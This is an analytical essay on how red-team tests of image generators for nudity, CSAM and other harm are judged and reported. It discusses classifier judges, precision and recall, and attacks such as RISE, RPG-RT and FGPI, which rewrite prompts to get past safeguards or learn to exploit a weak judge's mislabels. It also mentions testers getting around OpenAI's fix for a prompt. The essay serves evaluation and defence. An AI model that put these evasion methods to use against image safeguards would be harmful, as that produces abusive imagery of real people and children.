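A tester who relies on a classifier infers that an image with a low score is not CSAM. The reliability of that inference depends on how often the classifier misses CSAM, which few people can check because the necessary images are illegal to possess. A developer without lawful access to them can combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, but the combination misses any image that either tool misses. If the first recognises 90 percent of relevant images and the second 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated, the combination recognises only 72 percent. It would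 also miss sexualised images of clothed children, because they contain no nudity.

Vendors of CSAM classifiers face little commercial pressure to publish error rates. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, with Thorn's and Google's accounting for most of the use that platforms disclose. The article calls for model cards, which describe how a model performs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a model card for its own CSAM image classifier. The most important figures in a model card for a tester are the share of illegal images the classifier misses and the share of lawful images it flags. The share missed should be reported separately for photographs and AI-generated images, because a classifier that works well on photographs may do worse on generated images.

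### Stability AI's two numbers

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has published results from the first of these substitutes. Between April 2024 and April 2025, it used prompts about adult nudity and sexual activity to stress-test all of its generative models for the ability to produce CSAM and related material. It found related problems in none of them.

The first number means that, by the company's own account, every model went through some version of the adult-content test. The published summary leaves out how many models, prompts and attempts the testing involved, and whether the company's filters were on.

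The second number is harder to interpret, because the summary doesn't define a problem. If no model produced adult sexual content, the zero is some evidence that an ingredient was missing. If some models did produce it, and the company decided that this did not amount to a CSAM problem, the zero rests on a judgement that the models would not combine what they had learned, which the test could not check. The company also retrains models before release if it finds harmful capabilities, and it is unclear from the summary whether a model that failed, was retrained and then passed would count towards the zero.

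Even on the favourable reading, a percentage of models does not measure how often attacks succeed. A model that fails once in ten attempts counts the same as one that fails once in a million. The zero also does not cover retraining by users, which matters because Stability AI releases some of its models openly.

Stability AI's figure for its training data is also zero, but the company ran hash lists from Thorn and the IWF on only a subset of its current data. Its 13 reports to NCMEC don't contradict either figure, since they concern activity it detected on its own service, such as attempts to upload known images.

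A British police unit, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, provided better evidence when it helped red-team Stable Diffusion 3 before its release. The exercise produced no CSAM. If the officers asked for the prohibited material itself, their test did not depend on a substitute. But Stability AI does not give the number of attempts or mention retraining in its summary, so the testing could have been thorough or brief.

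The Tech Coalition warns against judging a company by its number of failures, because 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million. Its members are technology companies, which benefit if the public is slow to condemn a high count, but the arithmetic is correct and applies equally to a count of zero. The coalition advises readers to treat missing information about method as a limit on what a result can support. However, it sets no minimum number of attempts and names no substitute that every developer should use, so Stability AI's test neither meets nor fails a standard.

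Authorised testing in Britain could make the substitutes more useful, even to developers who never receive an authorisation. An approved body could run the adult-content test and a direct test on the same models, then publish how often the first gives false reassurance:

false reassurance rate = models that pass the substitute but fail the direct test ÷ all models that pass the substitute

If 20 models passed the adult-content test and 3 of them then produced CSAM, the rate would be 15 percent. The body could publish that figure and the attack budget for each test without releasing any prompts or images.

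## Deciding whether an image breaks the rules

Every attack success rate depends on a judge, which is the person, classifier or model that decides whether an image is a violation. Different judges can give very different rates for the same attack. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) checked the images from one automated attack with three classifiers. The average success rate was 51 percent with NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, 12 percent with Q16, which looks for inappropriate content in general, and under 2 percent with Stable Diffusion's own safety filter.

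### From a picture to a yes or no

An automatic judge scores each image, usually between 0 and 1, on how well the image fits a criterion that defines a violation. If the score reaches a set threshold, the image counts as a violation.

NudeNet looks for exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers choose which body parts count and what score is high enough, and their choices vary. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45, while *GEM* (2026) uses 0.6 to count violations and 0.2 to decide which pictures to censor for readers. The lower threshold makes sense for censoring because covering a harmless picture does little damage. *SHIFT* (2026) includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies in its list and treats an image as inappropriate after one detection, so a picture of somebody barefoot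 on a beach could count.

Q16 has no such list. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how Q16 compares an image's vector with a few stored ones, much as Stable Diffusion's filter does. A reader can't tell from the stored vectors what counts as unsafe.

A vision-language model takes a picture and written instructions and replies in text, so testers can state the criterion for a violation in plain words that others can read and dispute. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, a written definition of each violation, including how to score borderline cases, and asked for a score and a short reason. Their threshold for a violation was 0.7.

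A small change in the threshold can greatly change the result. The researchers tested several thresholds on 582 sexual images. People had labelled 216 of these, or 37 percent, as explicit violations. Based on the reported error rates, Gemini flagged about 45 percent of the images at a threshold of 0.7 and about 15 percent at 0.8. A developer could therefore cut its reported failure rate by two-thirds by raising the threshold, without changing the product.

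Some vision-language models also refuse to judge images. GPT-4.1 refused 242 of the 582 images. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) counts every image that GPT-4o declines to score as unsafe. Treating GPT-4.1's refusals the same way would count at least 26 acceptable images as violations, because the set contains only 216 actual violations.

A yes-or-no judge can also give an excellent score to a safeguard that ruins the image model. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that NudeNet and Q16 often label meaningless noise as safe. Their own judge labels images as safe, a partial violation, a full violation, or not relevant to the prompt, and the last label catches ruined images.

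### Precision, recall and agreement

Two figures describe how well a judge matches human labels:

precision = violations the judge flags ÷ all images the judge flags

recall = violations the judge flags ÷ all violations

Suppose people label 1,000 images and find 200 violations. A judge flags 240 images, including 160 of the 200 violations. Its precision is 160 ÷ 240, or 67 percent, and its recall is 160 ÷ 200, or 80 percent. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

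Human labels are only a good yardstick if people agree with each other. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose three people each label the same ten images. All three call two of the images violations and four acceptable. They disagree on the other four, two of which get two votes for "violation" and two of which get one. Across all ten images, pairs of annotators agree 73 percent of the time. Since 12 of the 30 labels are "violation", people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.44.

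### Checking automatic judges against people

For *RISE*, Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,300 generated images. Annotators rated each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as positive. The researchers then tested Gemini and four judges common in earlier work: NudeNet, Q16, CLIP-NSFW (a classifier of sexual content) and InternVL2 (an open vision-language model). The table gives precision and recall for nudity, in percent.

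| System that made the images | Explicit violations | Gemini | InternVL2 | CLIP-NSFW | Q16 | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | 87 / 76 | 70 / 83 | 70 / 95 | 58 / 87 | 88 / 55 |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 67 / 70 | 35 / 79 | 25 / 11 | 27 / 57 | 67 / 8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | 51 / 73 | 19 / 88 | 23 / 27 | 16 / 81 | 60 / 12 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 | 68 / 71 | 33 / 95 | 63 / 57 | 80 / 19 | 71 / 24 |
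| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | 56 / 91 | 29 / 95 | 28 / 77 | 22 / 9 | 17 / 5 |

The older judges did reasonably well on Leonardo.ai, a commercial service that produced many explicit images, but much worse on the better-guarded systems. NudeNet found only about 4 of the 53 violations from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image model. Q16's precision on DALL·E 3's images was 27 percent, no better than picking images at random, since 28 percent of them were violations. InternVL2 found nearly every violation from GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model, but it flagged about 60 of the 64 images.

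NudeNet can also flag harmless images. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a vision-language judge in *VisualErase* because it often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. They were testing their own safeguard, and fewer flags would make it look better. Their complaint is still compatible with the low recall in *RISE*, because a detector of exposed body parts can flag a harmless picture of bare skin and also miss a violation that an attacker has depicted indirectly.

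Gemini was the most balanced judge in the audit, though the comparison favoured it. Kharlapenko and colleagues revised its criteria after inspecting mistakes in pilot runs and chose its threshold using human labels, while the other judges' thresholds came from earlier papers. Counting borderline images as negative also lowers the precision of any judge built to catch milder content. Some samples are so small that one more correct detection among the 22 violations from Nano Banana 2 would have doubled NudeNet's recall.

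The annotators were among the paper's authors at White Circle, which sells safety services and presented its own attack in the same paper. An outside group could have labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them. Other studies have used parts of this approach. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) had five students label 2,000 images for each of ten methods, and the two annotators for *SHIFT* did not know whether an image came from the original or the modified model.

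### What an attack learns from a weak judge

Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three earlier attacks, scored the images with the kind of judge each attack originally used, and then rescored them with Gemini. A "curiosity-driven" attack, which trains a language model to write varied prompts, succeeded 100 percent of the time when scored by an image classifier from Falcons.ai and 0 percent when scored by Gemini. Their reconstruction of an attack called FGPI succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts with the original kind of judge and on 5 with Gemini.

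The third attack was RPG-RT. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) had reported that it succeeded 31.33 percent of the time against DALL·E 3. In the rerun, NudeNet counted a success for 17 of 33 prompts, or 52 percent, while Gemini flagged 3 images from 990 requests, or 0.3 percent. These percentages exaggerate the fall because the first counts prompts and the second counts images. Counted by prompt, Gemini flagged images for at most 3 of the 33, or 9 percent, which is still far below 52.

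RPG-RT's training explains how this can happen. A language model rewrites a prompt many times and sends each version to the image generator. RPG-RT sorts the results into refusals, images that NudeNet labels safe, and images that it labels unsafe, then trains the language model to prefer prompts that led to "unsafe" images. On a well-guarded system, a truly explicit image rarely gets through, but a harmless image that NudeNet mislabels as unsafe passes every safeguard and earns the same reward. The attack therefore learns to produce images that NudeNet mislabels. These errors also affect RPG-RT's severity score, because Cao and colleagues trained it on images sorted by NudeNet.

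Rewarding the attacks with Gemini's scores raised their success rates. On a local test system with a permissive filter, the curiosity-driven attack's success rate rose from 0 to 13.0 percent of images, and the FGPI reconstruction's rose from 2.9 to 8.3 percent. On DALL·E 3, RPG-RT's success rate rose from 0.3 to 1.7 percent. But Gemini also measured the improvement, so part of the increase could come from prompts that exploit Gemini's mistakes.

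Researchers who build safeguards face the same problem when NudeNet both steers a model away from nudity and grades the result, because the model may avoid only the nudity that NudeNet can detect. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) acknowledges this possible bias and rechecks its results with the Falcons.ai classifier. A second judge that wasn't used to steer the model is a useful check, but it can miss the same images as the first. For violence, the paper compares GPT-4o's safety scores with Q16's across models and settings and finds a correlation of 0.943. The two judges would therefore rank safeguards similarly, but both could still overstate how often the safeguards fail. In the *RISE* audit, Q16 flagged every violent image from DALL·E 3, but only 24 percent of the images it flagged were violent.

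Kharlapenko and colleagues also found falls in success rate that a weak judge does not explain. They reran three other attacks, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, which succeeded 92 to 100 percent of the time on older open models and never on DALL·E 3. The success rate on DALL·E 3 was also zero under the attacks' own judges, so the likely cause is DALL·E 3's stronger safeguards. The test of RPG-RT used different prompts from the original test, because Cao and colleagues had not published their ten prompts. It casts serious doubt on the 31.33 percent figure but does not show how many of the original images were real violations.

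Kharlapenko and colleagues did not rerun every attack with a high reported rate. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 35.58 percent of its prompts worked on DALL·E 3. Its main experiments count a prompt as successful if NudeNet detects a sensitive body part, or gives a score above 0.8, in any of three images. Someone would have to review the DALL·E 3 images by hand to find out how many broke the rules.

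### Correcting the flagged rate

A tester who knows a judge's precision and recall can estimate the true rate of violations:

true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the violations the judge missed. In the example above, the judge flagged 24 percent of the images, and 24 × 0.67 ÷ 0.80 gives the correct rate of 20 percent.

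*RISE* provides data to test the first half of this correction. In the last stage of its own attack on DALL·E 3, Gemini flagged at least one image for 24.44 percent of the prompts. Human reviewers confirmed 13.33 percent of all prompts, or 55 percent of the flagged ones. Gemini's precision on DALL·E 3 was 67 percent in the calibration sample and 59 percent in a slightly different sample, so the predicted confirmed shares would have been 16.4 and 14.4 percent of all prompts. In an earlier stage, Gemini flagged 11.84 percent of prompts and reviewers confirmed 5.16 percent, or only 44 percent of the flagged ones.

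Precision changes between samples because it depends on how common violations are. The judge in the example catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable images. If only 50 of the next 1,000 images are violations, it catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 other images. Its precision falls from 67 to 30 percent, although the judge is no worse. A tester who applied the old precision would estimate a violation rate of about 11 percent, more than double the real 5 percent. The DALL·E 3 figures fit this pattern, since the stage with fewer confirmed violations also had the lower precision.

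How researchers choose images for calibration matters for the same reason. Kharlapenko and colleagues included extra high-scoring images in their main nudity sample to study difficult cases. They also measured precision for single images, but each prompt in their attack had three images, so it had three chances of a false alarm. An attack that searches for high scores can cause more false alarms by finding images that Gemini misjudges.

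A calibration sample can work well when it resembles the images in the test. On GPT-Image-2, people confirmed about 65 percent of the flagged prompts, close to the 68 percent in the calibration sample. On Nano Banana 2, they confirmed 56 to 60 percent, against 56 percent in the sample. The labelled images for these newer systems included some that the attack had produced, which may be why the figures are close.

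The 13.33 percent for DALL·E 3 is a lower bound, because people reviewed only the images Gemini had flagged. Dividing it by Gemini's 70 percent recall gives about 19 percent, but that estimate is rough because the recall figure also comes from single images in an unrepresentative sample. To measure missed violations properly, a tester has to label a random sample of the images the judge passed.

For most results outside nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues did not review every flagged image. They report a precision-adjusted attack success rate, which is the flagged rate multiplied by precision, without dividing by recall. For suicide-related images on DALL·E 3, this lowered the rate from 21.4 percent to 10.1 percent. But Gemini found only 37 percent of the suicide-related violations in the calibration sample, and dividing by that recall would raise the estimate to about 27 percent. Leaving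 out recall makes White Circle's own attack look less successful, but a developer that adjusted its failure rate in the same way would make its product look safer.

### OpenAI's ten judgements

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI ran its automated grader at high reasoning effort and used the consensus of ten judgements per image. Repeating a judgement reduces random error. If each judgement of a certain violation is correct 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least six of the ten will be correct about 97 percent of the time. But OpenAI does not define "consensus", and if all ten judgements had to agree, the grader would catch that violation only about 11 percent of the time.

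Repetition does not correct a consistent mistake. A grader that doesn't recognise a hate symbol will probably miss it ten times in a row. OpenAI's system card gives no precision or recall for the grader against human labels, so readers can't tell how common such mistakes are.

Violations that the grader missed would affect OpenAI's main safety result too. In standard mode, the grader found 685 violations, and the safety checks missed 27 of them. An image that both the grader and the checks wrongly passed appears in neither number. Suppose the grader missed a tenth of all violations, or about 76 images, and the checks missed half of those. Then 65 violations would have reached users instead of 27. The grader and the image check are both reasoning systems that apply OpenAI's policies, so they may well miss the same images. OpenAI could test this by having people label a few hundred of the images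 that the grader passed.

### When people disagree

Kharlapenko and colleagues' annotators agreed on nudity with a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57, depending on which system made the images. They agreed less on 433 DALL·E 3 images in other categories, with a kappa of 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Gemini's precision in these categories was only 47 to 53 percent.

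How an image should be interpreted often depends on context. A red liquid may be blood or paint, and surrounding objects can make either reading plausible. Some of Gemini's apparent errors are therefore on images that people also disagree about, and a better model would not eliminate those errors.

In such categories, the success rate depends on how many annotators must agree. In the ten-image example, two images were labeled violations by all three annotators, four by at least two, and six by at least one. The same labels therefore give a rate of 20, 40 or 60 percent. Publishing all three rates would show readers how much the result depends on disputed images, which they can't see from the majority rate alone.

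Only one person labelled the *RISE* calibration images for hate and suicide on the newer systems, so agreement between labellers can't be measured. White Circle is also withholding its criteria for both categories because it considers the risk of misuse higher. That may be sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the judge in the category where people agreed least.

The low agreement may be partly due to the instructions. Annotators received the three labels without a detailed rubric or examples, while Gemini had a long written definition. A rubric would probably raise kappa, but it could do so by teaching a few colleagues to settle doubtful cases the same way. People from the groups a hateful image targets might still judge it differently.

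## How strong the attack must be

Even a perfect judge can only count the violations that an attack produces, so a success rate depends on the attack as well as the product. An attack's strength depends on the attacker's access to the system, how much the attack adapts to that system, the attack budget, and the skill the attacker needs.

The skill an attacker needs is the hardest of these to state, because it falls when somebody publishes a tool. White Circle's founder told Ars Technica that nobody needs a frontier model to break a frontier model's defences, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). White Circle's attack, RISE, uses a language model that anyone can download. But Kharlapenko and colleagues ran that model on four Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, and it took a research team to design the attack. White Circle plans to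 publish the code, though not the prompts that worked, and repeating the attack will then take much less skill than designing it did.

### Families of attack

Fixed prompts take little skill to run and can require as little as one request each. They miss any weakness their compilers did not think of, and they become less effective as developers block them. Kharlapenko and colleagues sent newer systems 2,048 prompts that another team had developed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and published. By Gemini's scoring, 0.8 percent worked on DALL·E 3 and none worked on GPT-Image-2.

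Human testers can follow up strange results that a fixed list of prompts doesn't cover. Mindgard's researchers reported their violent and sexualised ChatGPT images to OpenAI in May 2026 and received an automated reply, according to a BBC story on the news site MyJoyOnline. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around this. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images. Testers who reran only the original prompt could have concluded that the problem was solved. But people work slowly, so they rarely make enough attempts to estimate how often an attack succeeds, and the work can distress them. The researcher who found the problem said the images left him "shaken, and in tears".

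Automated rewriting starts with a prompt that the product refuses and changes the wording until the product returns an image. MACPrompt, for example, allows up to 100 requests for each prompt, though it typically stopped after about 30 when Kharlapenko and colleagues ran it. A rewriter stays close to the original prompt, so it can miss a failure that needs a completely different scene.

Results for one product are a poor guide to results for another. PGJ, which rewrites prompts, never produced nudity on DALL·E 3 in White Circle's tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) used PGJ and a second published attack, GenBreak, and reported worst-case safe rates of 54 percent for Google's Nano Banana Pro and about 20 percent for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It also reported that Seedream refused more requests but produced highly toxic images when its filters failed,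 so a count of refusals would have made Seedream look safer.

Learned attackers such as RPG-RT need successes to learn from, and a target that blocks nearly everything gives them almost none. RPG-RT gets around this by starting from prompts that people have written. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that most of its successful prompts repeated or recombined parts of those originals. When they substituted simpler starting prompts, RPG-RT found no violations. Its success rate may therefore reflect the skill of the people who wrote the starting prompts more than anything the model learned.

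RISE searches over strategies, which are general written instructions for composing prompts. A language model applies each strategy to several scenes, the target model makes three images from each prompt, and Gemini scores the images. RISE then revises the more promising strategies and repeats the process. This can uncover approaches that no person wrote down, but it finds only failures that Gemini detects. RISE also sends only text, so it would miss a failure that requires an uploaded photograph or a series of edits.

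### What RISE found

RISE uses 2,500 requests to develop strategies for a target. It then keeps the best five unchanged and uses another 1,500 requests on them, giving more to those that keep working. The second stage makes three requests per prompt, so it tests about 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced at least one violation.

| | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
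|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, first stage | 5.16 | 5.72 | 1.52 |
| Nudity, second stage | 13.33 | 9.47 | 3.27 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Hate | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

Human reviewers confirmed the successes for nudity and for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other figures are precision-adjusted estimates.

In the second stage, the attacker needed about 23 requests for each successful nudity prompt on DALL·E 3, 32 on Nano Banana 2 and 92 on GPT-Image-2. These figures exclude the 2,500 requests used to find the strategies. On Leonardo.ai, a more permissive commercial service, 40.1 percent of the prompts succeeded in the first stage alone.

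Of the table's three systems, DALL·E 3 was the weakest for nudity and the strongest for self-injury and graphic violence. That difference may come partly from the attack. The usual prompt-writing model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with its refusals removed, found too few violations in those last two categories on DALL·E 3, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-4.1. They also sent about 1,500 requests in each hate and suicide run against DALL·E 3, but only 1,000 in each of those runs against the newer systems. Each result in the table therefore depends on both the attack and the product, and a small difference between two columns doesn't establish which product is safer.

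RISE is also designed to raise its own success rate by keeping the strategies that work. The 13.33 percent rate for DALL·E 3 is for an attacker who has already made 2,500 requests in preparation. Someone making a first attempt would probably do worse.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether a learned attacker that beats a permissive filter can also beat a strict one. In both tests, they put the open image model FLUX.2 behind OpenAI's moderation software, which scores sexual content from 0 to 1. The permissive filter blocked only images that scored at least 0.85, while the strict filter blocked any that scored at least 0.05.

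After training on the permissive version with Gemini's scores as the reward, the curiosity-driven attack succeeded against that version with 13.0 percent of images, and the FGPI reconstruction with 8.3 percent. Neither succeeded against the strict version. Training them directly on the strict version didn't help, because they had almost no successes to learn from.

RISE succeeded with 2.87 percent of prompts in small runs on the strict test system, which a tester with only those two attackers might have concluded was safe. With a different prompt-writing model and a budget of 5,000 requests, it reached 3.91 percent, and then 6.82 percent after the researchers trained that model on RISE's earlier results. RISE's rate counts prompts while the other two count images, but the other two were zero and would also be zero if counted by prompt.

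Small choices in an attack's design also matter. Ranking strategies by their average result instead of their best few results cut RISE's success rate from 2.87 to 0.92 percent. A developer who tested with the weaker version would have reported a failure rate two-thirds lower for the same safeguards.

A simple calculation gives the value of a failed attack. Suppose a tester thinks that a product is equally likely to be safe or to have a serious weakness, and let *d* be the chance that the attack would find the weakness if it existed. After the attack fails:

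chance that the weakness exists = (1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*)

If *d* is 5 percent, the chance falls only from 50 to 49 percent, but if *d* is 90 percent, it falls to 9 percent. All 240 plain prompts that Choi and colleagues sent to OpenAI's chatbots failed, although a better attack on the same requests succeeded up to 86 percent of the time, so the plain prompts had a very low *d*.

The same reasoning applies to White Circle's claim that rival attacks no longer work. Kharlapenko and colleagues first tested SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt on older models and came within four percentage points of the published success rates, so these attacks' failures on DALL·E 3 are credible. They had no usable code for FGPI and another attack, JANUS, and rebuilt both from descriptions. Those two may have failed partly because the copies were weaker than the originals, and White Circle benefits if its own attack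 looks like the only one that works.

### OpenAI's fixed list and White Circle's search

OpenAI and White Circle got opposite results when they compared Flare, the faster of the two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5, with Images 2.0. On OpenAI's fixed list of sexual prompts, the share that led to a prohibited image reaching the user fell from 2.07 percent with Images 2.0 to 1.04 percent with Flare. White Circle's adaptive attack succeeded more often on Flare than on GPT-Image-2, the version of Images 2.0 that OpenAI offers to developers. Its success rate for nudity rose from 3.3 to 7.8 percent, according to EURweb, which cites Startup Fortune.

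OpenAI's percentages are consistent with a list of 193 sexual prompts, with Images 2.0 failing on four and Flare on two. OpenAI compared the versions using McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where their outcomes differed. The test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if neither version were better, and OpenAI treated a probability below 5 percent as statistically significant. Even if Flare had fixed all four failures and added none, the probability would have been 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5 percent, so no successor could have shown a significant improvement over Images 2.0 on that list. The fall from four failures to two is therefore very weak evidence that Flare is safer.

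The two tests also measure different things. OpenAI tested whether the new version handles a known list better, while White Circle searched for requests that work, so one update could improve the first result and worsen the second. Watson reports that White Circle suggests the newer models were easier to attack either because more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions or because developers may have prioritized capabilities over safeguards. White Circle has not shown that either explanation is correct.

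The absolute rates aren't directly comparable either, partly because White Circle gives each prompt three attempts. If Flare produced a violation in 1.04 percent of images and the attempts were independent, about 3.1 percent of prompts would produce at least one violation in three attempts. The two organisations may also have tested different sets of checks, since OpenAI evaluated its complete safety system and White Circle sent requests through a public API. Neither difference explains why the rates moved in opposite directions, because each organisation presumably used the same rules for both versions.

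The gap is even larger for hate on the older model. OpenAI found that 0.36 percent of hateful prompts got a prohibited image past the safeguards of Images 2.0, while White Circle estimates that 31 percent of its prompts succeeded on GPT-Image-2. Giving each prompt three attempts would raise OpenAI's rate to only about 1 percent. The two organizations may define hate differently, and White Circle's estimate depends on one person's labels.

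White Circle's retest leaves some doubt about how much worse the newer models are. The 3.3 percent for GPT-Image-2 matches the human-confirmed rate in the RISE preprint, but EURweb reports only that White Circle calibrated its criteria against human reviewers, not that people confirmed the new successes. If the newer OpenAI model's 7.8 percent is the share Gemini flagged, it should be compared with the 5.06 percent Gemini flagged on GPT-Image-2. The same problem affects Google's models. EURweb reports a rise from 9.5 percent on Nano Banana 2 to 20.7 percent on Nano Banana 2.1, but Gemini had flagged 15.8 percent on the older model. If Gemini's rates were used throughout, both increases would remain but be smaller.

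Part of the increase may also reflect a better-prepared attacker. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that strategies from one search can serve as the starting point for a search on a new target, and White Circle may have begun the retest with strategies that had worked on the older models. EURweb doesn't report the starting strategies, budget or number of prompts. If White Circle again tested about 500 prompts, the successes rose from roughly 16 to 39, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if each prompt were independent. But prompts from the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, so one strategy that happened to work could account for much of the rise.

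OpenAI's result is evidence that Flare did not get measurably worse on this list, and OpenAI limits its findings to the fixed test set and the configurations it evaluated. White Circle's result is evidence that a determined attacker can get prohibited nudity from Flare. It also suggests that this has become easier, but confirming this would take several fresh searches on both versions, with equal budgets and human review of every flagged image. Neither result measures how often ordinary users see prohibited images.

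OpenAI released a newer version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. OpenAI lists a separate system card for it. Neither side's result for 2.5 can replace a test of 2.6.

### The strongest attacker or the ordinary user

In computer security, testers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and will adapt to it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied this principle to image classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing whether machine-learning systems withstand deliberate attacks. One argument for testing image generators against the strongest feasible attacker is that once a skilled attacker finds a successful method, it can spread to many people who have no skill. Mindgard's prompt began as a joke that people were passing around, and RISE's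 strategies often worked for scenes other than the ones used to find them.

The argument for testing misuse as it occurs is that most misuse needs no clever method. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 of children (described in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual*). Users could get these images by asking Grok to edit a photograph on X. AI Forensics needed only one plain request to get seven of nine popular editing models to undress a person.

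Many people who make these images also appear to have weak motives. Infobae reports that in a survey of the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, published by Google in July, 20 percent of those who admitted making AI nudes had done it "for fun" or "as a joke", and about a third were experimenting with the technology. A modest barrier might stop many of them, even if it would not stop White Circle.

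A tester who uses only unlimited attacks or only plain requests may be unable to tell some products apart. An attacker with an unlimited budget will probably find some failure in almost any product, and a pass or fail result then cannot separate a product that complies with the first request from one that complies only on the 92nd. Plain requests expose an unguarded product immediately, but IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* notes that major services such as ChatGPT and Gemini have safeguards against requests to undress people. If several such services block every plain request, the test cannot rank them.

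The amount of harm depends on how many people use each route:

prohibited images ≈ plain requests × their success rate + skilled requests × their success rate

Suppose users send a million plain requests and 0.1 percent succeed, producing 1,000 harmful images. Suppose also that 100 skilled attackers each send 1,500 requests and succeed once every 92 requests, as RISE did on GPT-Image-2, producing about 1,600 more. In this invented case, a developer who blocked only the plain requests or only the skilled attacks would leave much of the harm in place.

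A sensible evaluation would therefore run both tests and report them separately, since an average of the two would describe neither kind of user. RISE gives a reasonable minimum for the strong test. A small company carried it out with public models and a few thousand requests per target, so an attacker with these resources is realistic.

### Conditions for an adequate test

Four of Carlini and colleagues' recommendations for image classifiers also suit image generators: adapt the attack to the defence, use several kinds of attack, confirm that each attack works on an undefended model, and show how success changes with the attacker's budget. For classifiers, the budget is usually how much the attacker may alter a picture, whereas for a commercial image generator it is mainly the number of requests.

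An adaptive attack has to respond to the finished product with all its safeguards switched on. OpenAI's fixed list doesn't meet this condition, though it is a quick way to check whether an update has brought back an old problem. Neither do prompts that an adaptive attack found on another model, as the poor results of the 2,048 borrowed prompts show. For an open-weight model, the tester also needs white-box attacks, because anyone who downloads the model can use them.

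Using several families of attacks helps catch weaknesses that any one family would miss. For each kind of harm, the tester should report the success rate of the most successful attack rather than the average, because adding weak attacks lowers the average without making the product safer. If one attack succeeds 20 percent of the time and nine others always fail, the average is 2 percent. Adding ten more attacks that always fail would lower it to 1 percent.

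A positive control is a test on a deliberately weakened system, where a working attack should succeed. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real product is not evidence that the product's defenses work. A developer can create a weakened system by switching off a check. Outsiders usually can't, but OpenAI's API offers two moderation settings for its GPT-Image models, a default and a much more permissive one, so an outside tester could run the same attack on both.

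A single easy control isn't enough to show that an attack is strong. The curiosity-driven attack and the FGPI reconstruction would both have passed one because they worked at a filter threshold of 0.85, but they missed weaknesses that RISE found at 0.05. A better control would be to tighten the filter in steps and record where each attack stops working. If an attack fails well before the filter reaches the product's own setting, its failure on the product is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

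The last condition is to plot the attack's success rate against its budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester stopped too early, and the final rate is probably too low. A flat curve shows that a larger budget would not help this attack, though a different attack might still do better. Kharlapenko and colleagues report rates for two stages, which is more informative than a single rate but not enough to draw a curve. On GPT-Image-2 the rate more than doubled between the stages, so a tester who had stopped after the first would have underestimated what the attack could do.

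A low success rate per prompt can still give an attacker a high chance of success after a moderate number of requests. If each prompt has a 3.27 percent chance of working, and the prompts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 of them has an 81 percent chance of at least one success. At three requests per prompt, that takes 150 requests. A developer could use the curve of success against number of requests to decide how soon its monitoring must suspend an account that keeps sending prohibited requests. Kharlapenko and colleagues completed runs of 2,500 requests against each of the three main commercial systems, so any monitoring those systems applied did not stop the runs before they finished.

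## Counting successes and stating uncertainty

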